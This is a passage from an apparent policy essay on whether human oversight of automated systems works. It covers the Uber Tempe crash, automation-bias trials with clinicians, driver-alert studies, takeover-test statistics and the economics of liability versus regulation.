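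Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would consider whether the use is acceptable at all, how much the decision depends on individual judgement, and whether the algorithm is accurate enough for what is at stake. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would need experiments showing that they can, ideally with members of the public first and then with the professionals who would do the work. Without such evidence, Green would presume that oversight doesn't work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it. After approval, the agency would have to keep monitoring how its staff use the algorithm.

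Green rejects removing the human and letting the algorithm decide. Some of the critique doesn't carry over to safety-critical AI. Green fears that better oversight would help to legitimize uses that are unjust however accurate they are, such as police facial recognition, but few people object in principle to a car that brakes for pedestrians. The experiments should also be easier in safety-critical work, because there is usually a fact to check against, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. People can disagree indefinitely about whether a criminal sentence was right.

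### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applied the term to operators who take the blame for an accident over which they had limited control. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation for working.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made a partial meltdown worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers soon reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level the operators were trying to judge, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring fault in the pipes.

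Elish argues that certification can create the same effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. When an Air France crew failed to recover from a stall in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected, the autopilot had not malfunctioned by that standard, so only the pilots could be faulted. A takeover rule for cars could do the same if the authority checks that the car gives ten seconds' notice but never checks whether drivers can take over in that time.

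Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. People are more likely to blame the operator right after a well-publicized accident, when reporters know little beyond who was at the controls.

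### The test car in Tempe

Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame and did not address legal liability. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a test case for both. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car and streaming a television show on her phone.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, less than half the average takeover time in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard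 when braking could lessen the severity of a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the driver to intervene instead. Vasquez looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had removed several other protections. It had deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. It could check afterwards whether its drivers had followed procedures, but rarely did. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car to one, when other companies used two. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

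Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and took more than 90 test cars off Arizona's roads, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but in September 2020 prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023).

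The evidence probably explains much of the difference. Phone records tied one person to an obvious lapse on the night of the crash. Uber's failings consisted of many decisions over many months, and Arizona had no safety-focused approval process that would have required the company to defend them.

Tempe fits Elish's concept only in part. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. So she had some control and deserved some of the blame. But the NTSB also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and listed Uber's failure to guard against it among the contributing causes. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and made the Volvo's emergency braking available again. Vasquez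 was the last person able to prevent Herzberg's death, but people at Uber could have prevented it by taking these steps earlier.

Who bears the blame also depends on whether the case is civil or criminal. A civil jury can divide the blame, as the jury in *Benavides* did when it assigned a third to Tesla, but the criminal case over the Tempe crash had one defendant.

### Court rulings on token review

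Judges have begun to ask whether human reviewers actually affect decisions, though so far mainly in data-protection cases. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Green observes that a company could read this literally and escape the rule by having an employee click "approve".

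In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal closed much of that loophole in a case about another part of Uber's business. The company had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber had not shown that the review was more than symbolic. It treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered the company to explain them to the drivers.

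In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that had calculated a score for a woman before a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A decision can therefore count as automated even when a person takes the final step.

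These rulings show that a court can consider more than a reviewer's job title and expect the company to prove what the reviewer contributed. They are much less relevant to safety, because the test under Article 22 is whether a person really took part in the decision, not whether that person could catch a mistake. A radiologist who thinks hard about every scan but misses the same bleeds as the software would meet that test. Data-protection law also provides different remedies. It gives people explanations and a chance to contest the decision, neither of which helps an injured pedestrian. Neither court was interpreting Article 14 of the AI Act, although a lawyer could cite both rulings to argue that oversight must be real to be "effective".

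### What meaningful oversight would require

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has tried to describe real oversight. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives operators a means to intervene and override it.
- Operators have the information they need to understand and evaluate its decisions.
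- Operators have the agency to override a decision when appropriate.
- Their intentions fit the role, so that they are actually trying to prevent harm.

Employers can prevent any of these conditions from being met. Advisers in Poland's job centres could formally override software that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, targets rewarded staff for issuing many notices rather than accurate ones. The EDPS therefore puts much of the responsibility on organizations. It wants them to give reviewers enough time, training and protection from reprisals, and to investigate the whole system after a failure instead of scapegoating the operator.

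The paper is not binding and offers no legal interpretation. Its four conditions also suit an official deciding a case better than a driver watching a road. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a view of a lit street and full authority to take over, so she arguably met the first three. She may have failed the fourth, which requires intentions that fit the role, but a driver with excellent intentions can also stop paying attention after an uneventful hour. For safety-critical work, sustained attention needs to be a separate condition. The EDPS does recommend ways to maintain it, such as simulated anomalies that check whether the operator is still alert.

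### Systems that outrun their overseers

Even an attentive, well-supported overseer may be useless if the system acts too quickly. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a car's fuel injection, which no person could supervise in real time. This isn't a problem, because engineers understand fuel injection well enough to build in its limits beforehand. The harder cases are systems that people don't understand well enough to supervise. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, automated tests can catch some errors, but a person watching the changes often can't tell what they will do. Even the program's developers may not know.

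AI agents raise a related problem. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sorts a research leader's messages, drafts replies and declines invitations, dealing with dozens of items an hour. The agent saves the researcher little work if she approves each action, but if she reviews only the general pattern, she may discover a breach of confidence long after it happened.

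Baum and colleagues propose that the human overseer set rules, values and limits before the agent starts, including when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she inspects the logs and revises the rules. This would supplement intervention during the task. Similarly, car regulators already specify in advance when a Level 3 car must request a takeover and what it must do if nobody responds.

The proposal depends on the overseer foreseeing what could go wrong and on the agent applying her rules as she meant them. Baum and colleagues would hold her morally responsible for the outcome even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They do not propose a legal liability rule, and they distinguish a failure to write a good rule from the agent's failure to follow it. But if a court or an employer held her responsible for both, she could become the kind of crumple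 zone Elish describes, even though she wrote sensible instructions and couldn't check how the software interpreted them.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and still blame poor design. Engineers can improve oversight and measure the results. In security X-ray screening, software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments, records whether the screener notices them and gives immediate feedback. This keeps screeners alert and lets the employer measure how many threats they miss. Green accepts that having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can help, but considers it an open question how far such improvements can go. Manheim and Homewood agree that a well-designed system can use a human effectively.

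Defenders also point out that people sometimes succeed. The crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash overcame the same sensor fault. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania that found staff overrode many of its errors. These people were the last protection against a faulty machine, and an imperfect safeguard can be worth having if its failures are unrelated to the machine's.

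This reply is strong when the overseer is added to everything else the developer would have done, but much weaker when the overseer replaces something better. Uber relied on its safety driver to do what the Volvo's emergency braking might have done, and it would have had more reason to keep that braking on if nobody had been in the driving seat. A legal duty to have an overseer is therefore easiest to defend if it also forbids developers to use the overseer as a reason to omit other protections, at least until they have shown how often that person succeeds.

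### Proof before deployment

The two sides largely agree on that last point. Green wants experiments before an agency adopts an algorithm. The EDPS suggests public evaluation and approval before deployment, and standard measures of how well overseers perform. Manheim and Homewood think human supervision can work, but they insist that the developer or deployer must make a case that it is sufficient for the particular risk, not just state that there is a human in the loop. The case must cover the conditions supervision depends on and the ways it could fail. They would have it reviewed when the use changes. For example, a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain needs a new safeguard before it carries children alone.

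The NTSB reached a similar position after investigating the crash in Tempe. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts evaluate the plan before the state grants a testing permit. In its recommendation 7, HFES asks for the same kind of evidence from trials with representative users.

They disagree about what to do when the evidence is missing or poor. Green would keep the algorithm out of use. A hospital with too few radiologists might reasonably answer that patients are already waiting, that the software finds some bleeds sooner, and that having a tired doctor check it is better than a longer queue. The strength of that answer depends on the hospital's evidence that the doctor and the software together miss fewer bleeds than the doctor alone.

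## Whether testing, alerts and training make oversight work

To test whether doctors do better with software than alone, researchers can have the same doctors read the same scans with and without it. In one such experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 knee MRI scans for a ruptured anterior cruciate ligament, a common sports injury. Each clinician read all the scans twice, 14 days apart, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without, in random order.

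The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers linked 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made when using it to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on how contracts could guarantee human oversight, cites this figure as an example of the EU AI Act's oversight article "failing in exactly the way the provision anticipates and cannot prevent", but the figure alone doesn't show that the article failed in this way.

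### What the 45.5% means

The clinicians made 8,000 readings with the AI's help and got 290 wrong, compared with about 1,020 without it. The researchers counted a mistake as automation bias if the clinician had been right without the AI but was wrong with it, and the AI was wrong too. Of the 290 mistakes, 132 (45.5%) met that definition. In 833 other readings, a clinician who had been wrong alone got the right answer with the AI's help.

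Automation bias caused errors in 1.7% of all readings. The AI was wrong in about 560 readings that clinicians got right by themselves, and they switched to a wrong answer in 132 of these, or 24%. This rate is more useful for a safety rule than the 45.5% because it measures how often the overseer fails when the AI is wrong. The 45.5% is a share of mistakes, so it would rise if the AI prevented more of the other mistakes, even if clinicians became no easier to mislead.

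Even the 24% may be a little high, since people who read the same scan twice sometimes give different answers. In about 60 readings, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one although the AI was wrong, so the AI can't have persuaded them to switch. The experiment was also artificial, since the clinicians saw no patients and looked for a single injury in 200 scans. Several of the researchers worked for a medical AI company or held a patent on the software.

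Bauer's better argument is based on how the researchers prepared the clinicians. They explained how accurate the system was, showed examples of its mistakes and warned against relying on it when its stated confidence was low. A coloured bar on the screen repeated that warning. Mistakes from automation bias were still most common where the system's confidence was only 25%. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. They knew that it made mistakes, but they weren't aware of its effect on their own judgement, and Article 14 is meant to support that awareness.

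### Newer trials with doctors

Other experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
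|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last figure matches the one from the knee experiment by coincidence. The table compares results with good and bad advice but has no baseline without advice, so part of the drop comes from losing useful help. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 12 times in 40. Still, experience reduced the effect without removing it.

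Flawed AI advice can also mislead doctors when they can choose whether to consult the AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could ask ChatGPT for help. The researchers randomly gave some physicians error-free suggestions and others suggestions with serious errors. About 70% of each group consulted the chatbot, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

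A warning about the particular case may help more than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating, with a traffic-light colour, for each recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

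This trial is the best evidence here that an alert can improve a doctor's oversight, though the true benefit could be small. The trial can't show which of the two warnings worked. It also doesn't show that the doctors became more vigilant, because the traffic light marked which answers to distrust. Other models may detect errors planted by a researcher more easily than errors they would make themselves. If so, the light would stay green when an answer contained an error that those models would also make.

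Some doctors rely too little on AI and reject good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports of over-reliance in ten of them and of under-reliance in others. In one experiment, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics. A stern warning about AI errors could lead doctors to reject more good advice, so a test of oversight should include cases where the AI is right as well as cases where it is wrong.

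People may also question a machine more readily than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion that came from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI, 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen. The result suggests that automation bias depends partly on how the work is arranged, since the second reader's whole job in this study was to check the first opinion.

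Whether a trial detects the problem also depends on what it measures. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which radiology residents classified breast images and then chose how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents who had classified the image correctly still changed the patient's management to match the AI in 19.4% of cases. A trial that measured only classification would have missed these errors. Asking people how confident they are is not a substitute for measuring their decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy.

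### Drivers who learn the alarm's timing

Some of the most detailed evidence on alerts comes from cars on ordinary roads. For *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, filmed the drivers over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The cars checked for hands with a sensor in the steering wheel and did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor drivers.

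Autopilot's reminders started with a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, the car added one beep, then two, then a continuous tone while it slowed down. It also locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Of the 3,858 reminders recorded, 98% ended at the silent first stage.

| Per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage | 262 | 331 |
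| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car's reminders before the alerts became unpleasant. They let the alerts escalate less often, as the designers wanted. But in the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last, and the share spent looking away from the road rose by nine points. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

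The sensor made this easier because it detected turning force instead of attention. Drivers answered 126 reminders by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The sensor also missed drivers who were complying. In about half of the first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the message appeared. People who get frequent false alarms like these learn to clear the message without thinking about why it appeared.

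The share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% before the silent reminder to 56% during it, mostly because they turned to the display. A visual alert can therefore distract a driver who is watching the traffic, and a driver looking at a phone may not see it. This supports adding a sound or vibration early, although Mueller and colleagues point out that designers often start with gentle alerts to avoid startling or annoying people.

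Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back after a reminder started, and practice made no significant difference. This is close to the average takeover time in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, but putting a hand on the wheel is less demanding than taking over the driving. A driver can meet the car's requirement with a hand on the wheel without knowing that there is a lorry in the next lane.

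This study had no comparison group without reminders, and 12 of the 14 drivers were men. The researchers analysed behaviour around the reminders, not over whole trips, and couldn't code where drivers were looking in about a third of the cases. The study found that escalating alerts change what drivers do, but it didn't measure crashes, so it cannot show how many collisions the alerts prevent.

### What IIHS found when it rated the safeguards

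Regulators also need to know whether manufacturers can build better safeguards than these. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS rated 14 systems from nine brands and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

To test driver monitoring, engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, they also held a phone-sized foam block. No system detected everything it should have. Ford's came close but missed the foam block, BMW's did not react to a covered lens, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver-monitoring camera.

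IIHS wanted two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within ten seconds of the driver disengaging, and a third kind or an emergency slowdown within 20. Four systems met both criteria. Lexus Teammate, the only one with an acceptable rating, began both kinds of alert after four seconds and the slowdown after 16. Seven systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds.

At least one system did well in each category, so it would be feasible for a regulator to require these features. The ratings do not show that ten seconds is the right limit, or that drivers of better-rated cars crash less. They also describe the cars as they were in early 2024. IIHS expected rapid improvement, some of it through software updates, and the two Tesla systems it tested ran software from before the December 2023 recall.

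### Training, forgetting and software updates

The participants in these studies had more preparation than most people get. The knee clinicians saw examples of the AI's mistakes, and the physicians in the ChatGPT trial took a 20-hour course. The Tesla drivers received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. All three groups still did at least some of what the training was meant to prevent, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot eliminate automation bias.

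The training may still have helped. Everyone in each study received it, so the results can't show how untrained people would have done. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 doctors in that trial had been trained. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen group of the participants and count the planted errors that trained and untrained participants caught.

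They would also have to test both groups again later. Medical schools are beginning to teach the subject. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked through an exercise with a chatbot. Students who do well in that exercise may not catch more errors in a hospital five years later. In the Tesla study, drivers learned things from a month of daily use that partly contradicted what their instructors had taught them. Hundreds of trips on which looking away had no bad result can weaken the effect of an hour of instruction.

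HFES wants developers to renew training after software updates, but two road studies show how hard it is to measure an update's effects. The Teslas in a study by Mueller and colleagues ran 12 versions of the operating system, and the researchers did not examine their effects. IIHS also followed three groups of people driving Volvos as the software changed. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the groups used the system somewhat differently, but the researchers couldn't say for sure that the software was the reason. One group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system.

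The case for retraining after an update therefore rests mainly on logic. If an update changes when the car hands back control, a driver who isn't told can't be ready for the change.

### Automatic stops and withheld advice

When alerts and training fail, the system needs a safe state to fall back on. Of the 14 driving systems IIHS rated, only General Motors' met all three of the IIHS emergency requirements: to begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and keep automation off for the rest of the drive. Three systems met none of them.

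The Tesla study recorded 16 emergency slowdowns with lockouts, nine in the first week and one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues conclude that combining a slowdown with a lockout deters misuse, but 12 of the 16 involved the same driver, so the evidence is thin. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds. The slowdown alone had not persuaded them to drive without it, so the lockout was useful.

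A car that slows to a crawl or stops in its lane on a busy road could be hit from behind, because the next driver may not expect it. Some cars call for help partly to shorten the time they are exposed to a crash. In this small sample, there was one slowdown for every 760 miles on Autopilot. At anything like that rate, a large fleet would slow down so often that even a small risk of a rear-end crash each time would matter. Before fixing the details in law, a regulator should know how often cars stop unnecessarily, where they stop, and how often they are hit.

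As a gentler fallback, diagnostic software can withhold its advice. The researchers in the knee experiment took this idea from self-driving cars that hand control to the driver. They identified the range of AI outputs more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, and calculated what would have happened if the screen had hidden those diagnoses, which covered 16 of the 200 scans.

| Readings with AI help | All diagnoses shown | Risky diagnoses hidden |
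|---|---|---|
| Clinician misled by the AI | 132 | 77 |
| Clinician corrected by the AI | 833 | 806 |
| All mistakes | 290 | 265 |

Mistakes from automation bias fell by 42%, but total mistakes fell by only 9%. Clinicians also lost some good advice and made mistakes on scans where the AI's prediction was withheld. The researchers simulated this test by substituting the answers each clinician had given without the AI, rather than running it with people. They also used the same data to choose the risky range and to estimate the benefit, which tends to make a method look better than it is. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) reports that withholding poor predictions can improve the combined performance of people and AI. As with the head-scan software, the screen would have to make clear that a missing prediction does not mean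 the scan is normal.

### How many drivers a takeover test needs

Suppose a rule requires that at least 95% of drivers take over in time. A manufacturer tests 60 drivers, and all of them succeed. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the probability of this result would be

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%.

If the true rate were lower, the result would be even less likely. By convention, a probability below 5% is small enough to reject an explanation, so the regulator can reasonably conclude that more than 95% of such drivers would succeed.

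Now suppose that one of the 60 fails. Any of the 60 could have been the one, so the probability of no more than one failure at a true rate of 95% is

0.95^60 + 60 × 0.05 × 0.95^59 ≈ 0.046 + 0.145 = 0.192.

A car with a true rate of exactly 95% would score at least 59 out of 60 about one time in five. Although 59 out of 60 is 98.3%, the regulator can no longer rule out a true rate below 95%, and on the same convention it could be as low as about 92%. The manufacturer therefore lacks proof that its car meets the standard, though the car may still meet it.

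A rule that allows no failures among 60 drivers also rejects many good cars. If 98% of drivers can take over in time, the car still has a 70% chance of failing the test. Larger trials reduce this problem because they can allow a few failures.

| Drivers tested | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.6% | 30% |
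| 60 | 1 | 19.2% | 66% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 70% |

The manufacturer must choose one of these plans in advance and report every attempt. If it could repeat the 60-driver test and submit only the best result, a car at exactly 95% would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 15 attempts.

The calculation also assumes 60 different drivers who resemble the people who will buy the car. Testing six drivers ten times each would not be equivalent, because somebody who fails once is more likely to fail again. The drivers also should not be expecting an alarm. The Tesla drivers behaved differently after a month than in the first week, so a trial with people new to the car could miss the habits that matter most. A sensible protocol would let participants use the system for several weeks before the test.

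Even a well-run trial can't prove that people are extremely reliable. To show with 95% confidence that 99.9% of drivers take over in time, a manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 drivers without a single failure. Under a standard that requires only 95% of drivers to take over in time, up to one driver in 20 can be too late, and the car has to handle those cases without help.

### Which recommendations could support a legal threshold

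Testing with representative users (HFES's recommendation 7) has the strongest support. When the advice was wrong, the knee clinicians usually kept their own correct answer, while most of the mammogram readers got the answer wrong. Nobody could have predicted either rate from a description of the software. A regulator could require a minimum number of participants, a mix of correct and incorrect outputs, and a statistical pass mark. It would still have to decide how many failures to tolerate, which is a policy question that an experiment can't settle.

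The evidence is good enough to require that alerts escalate, reach the driver through more than one sense and end with the driver losing the feature (recommendation 8). Drivers respond to such a sequence, and manufacturers can already build it. The evidence doesn't establish that five seconds or ten is the right time for a first warning. An enforceable rule still needs a number, so regulators have to choose one, but they should revise it when they have crash data. They should also test the sensor against people trying to fool it, as IIHS did with its foam block.

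A legal duty to have a safe state (recommendation 9) is justified because some operators will always respond too late. The details need more evidence, particularly on where a car should stop and on whether doctors notice that software has stopped producing output.

Training (recommendation 10) has the weakest empirical support. The law can reasonably require developers to explain a system's limits and any update that changes them. But none of these studies identifies a number of training hours or a test score that predicts safe oversight. Until a trial does, a regulator shouldn't let a developer use a training course to justify a weaker alert or a missing safe state.

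## Whether rules or liability give developers the better incentive

Evidence that a safeguard works doesn't give a company a reason to pay for it. A camera that watches the driver's eyes adds to the cost of every car, but much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. The law can order the company to fit the camera, or it can let injured people sue if the company leaves it out. Economists have compared the two methods for decades, and many build on the work of Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard.

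### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each method costs to administer.

His formal version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how the first three work. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best if the company minimizes the total cost of care and accidents:

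x + p(x) × h

A company that faces only liability minimizes something smaller:

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is less)

Under liability, a company spends too little on safety if the victim might not sue or if the company's assets are less than the harm it could cause. But it knows its own risk, so it still spends more when the possible harm is greater, up to the limit of its assets. A regulator who can't observe each company's risk has to set one standard for all of them. That standard suits the average company, but it is too strict for safer ones and too lax for more dangerous ones.

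For oversight features, the developer knows its own system's faults, but a regulator can compare how people behave with many companies' products and so may know better how often drivers look away. Shavell shows that regulation gains an advantage when companies underestimate a risk that the regulator understands. A developer makes this kind of mistake when it assumes its operators are alert, and regulators can make it too, as the FAA did when it accepted Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

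Ability to pay matters because a company held liable can't lose more than it has, a limit that *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses. Tesla could pay any likely award. But a start-up with $5 million in assets could lose only that much, even if its diagnostic software did $50 million of harm.

The chance of a lawsuit also varies by product. A pedestrian knows that a car hit her, but a patient whose scan waited at the bottom of a list may never learn that software put it there. Victims are therefore more likely to sue over a missing alert in a car than over one in a hospital program, which strengthens the case for regulating the hospital program directly.

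Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, uses restaurant sprinklers to show how negligence can cost less to enforce than regulation. Sprinklers cut the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, and a regulator that inspects every restaurant for them spends $500 on each. A court also spends $500 per check, but it checks only after a fire, which happens to 1% of restaurants with sprinklers, so the average cost is $5 per restaurant. Random inspections would cost an average of $10, because they would have to cover 2% of restaurants to be an effective threat.

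This advantage probably disappears for features built into cars. An authority can test one design and approve every copy, so a $500,000 test of a model that sells 500,000 cars costs $1 per car. Courts and experts, meanwhile, have spent years on the single crash in *Benavides*. Shavell's argument applies better to how hospitals staff their oversight, because an inspector would have to visit each hospital and return whenever the rota changed.

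### A camera that costs $15 a year

Suppose a driver-monitoring camera costs $15 per car a year and prevents $40 of expected harm, for a net gain to society of $25. A developer that pays 33% of losses, the share the Miami jury assigned to Tesla, would save only $13.20 in damages by fitting the camera, so it leaves the camera out. It fits the camera only if its share of losses exceeds 37.5%, which is $15 divided by $40.

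These figures are hypothetical. They assume that the developer cares only about money, knows how much harm the camera prevents, and pays the same share in every case, whether or not it fitted the camera. They also assume that buyers won't pay extra for the camera. The calculation leaves out legal fees and damage to the company's reputation, and including them would make the camera more attractive.

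| What the developer expects to pay | Saving from the camera | Fits it for $15? |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | $40.00 | Yes |
| 33% of losses | $13.20 | No |
| 33%, but half the victims never sue | $6.60 | No |
| 50% of losses | $20.00 | Yes |
| 50%, but half the victims never sue | $10.00 | No |
| 33%, half never sue, and punitive damages add three times its payment | $26.40 | Yes |

A larger share solves the problem only if enough victims sue. When half of them don't, the developer's share has to exceed 75%.

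Punitive damages can make up for the suits that victims never bring, but juries don't award them every time. In the last row of the table, the developer fits the camera only if it expects punitive damages in more than about 42% of suits. Punitive damages can also lead developers to spend too much on precautions. If every victim sued and won punitive damages, the developer would save $52.80, and would fit even a $50 device that prevented only $40 of harm.

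Under a mandate, the developer's share and the number of lawsuits no longer matter. If the law bans the sale of cars without the camera, the developer compares $15 with its whole profit on the car. If the penalty is a fine, it deters the developer only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the developer saves by leaving the camera out.

A mandate does well here partly because every car is alike. Suppose instead that the camera prevents $70 of harm in cars that spend all day on motorways and $10 in cars that rarely leave town. The average is still $40, so a regulator who knows only the average requires cameras in both and wastes $5 on each town car. A developer who pays for 33% of the harm would save $23.10 on a motorway car and $3.30 on a town car, so it would fit cameras only in the motorway cars, where they are worth the money. If half the victims didn't sue,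 it would fit them in neither. Even weak liability can therefore do better than a uniform rule when risks differ widely, but only if it is strong enough to affect the most dangerous cases.

### What a negligence rule would change

The example so far uses strict liability, under which the developer pays its share even if it installed the camera. Under a negligence rule that requires the camera, a developer that installs it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

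Suppose accidents cost $100 per car a year without the camera and $60 with it. The developer again pays 33%.

| Rule | Cost without the camera | Cost with the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $33.00 | $15 + $19.80 = $34.80 |
| Negligence | $33.00 | $15.00 |

The negligence rule makes the camera clearly worthwhile for the developer. If half the victims never sue, the camera is still worthwhile, but only barely, because leaving it out then costs the developer $16.50.

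The result depends on a negligent developer paying towards all its accidents, as in Shavell's calculation. If a court awards damages only for accidents that the camera would have prevented, leaving out the camera costs the developer $13.20 again. Courts ask whether the missing precaution caused the injury, but they often can't tell which inattentive drivers a warning would have saved, so the real incentive probably lies between the two figures.

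The court also has to know that the camera was worth fitting. If it judges by what most carmakers did in 2019, as Tesla's supporters wanted, no carmaker is negligent when the whole industry leaves out the camera. A negligence rule therefore works best for features whose value researchers have already measured. Strict liability works better when only the developer knows that a feature would help, because the developer gains from fitting it even if no one asks for it.

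### When the operator shares the liability

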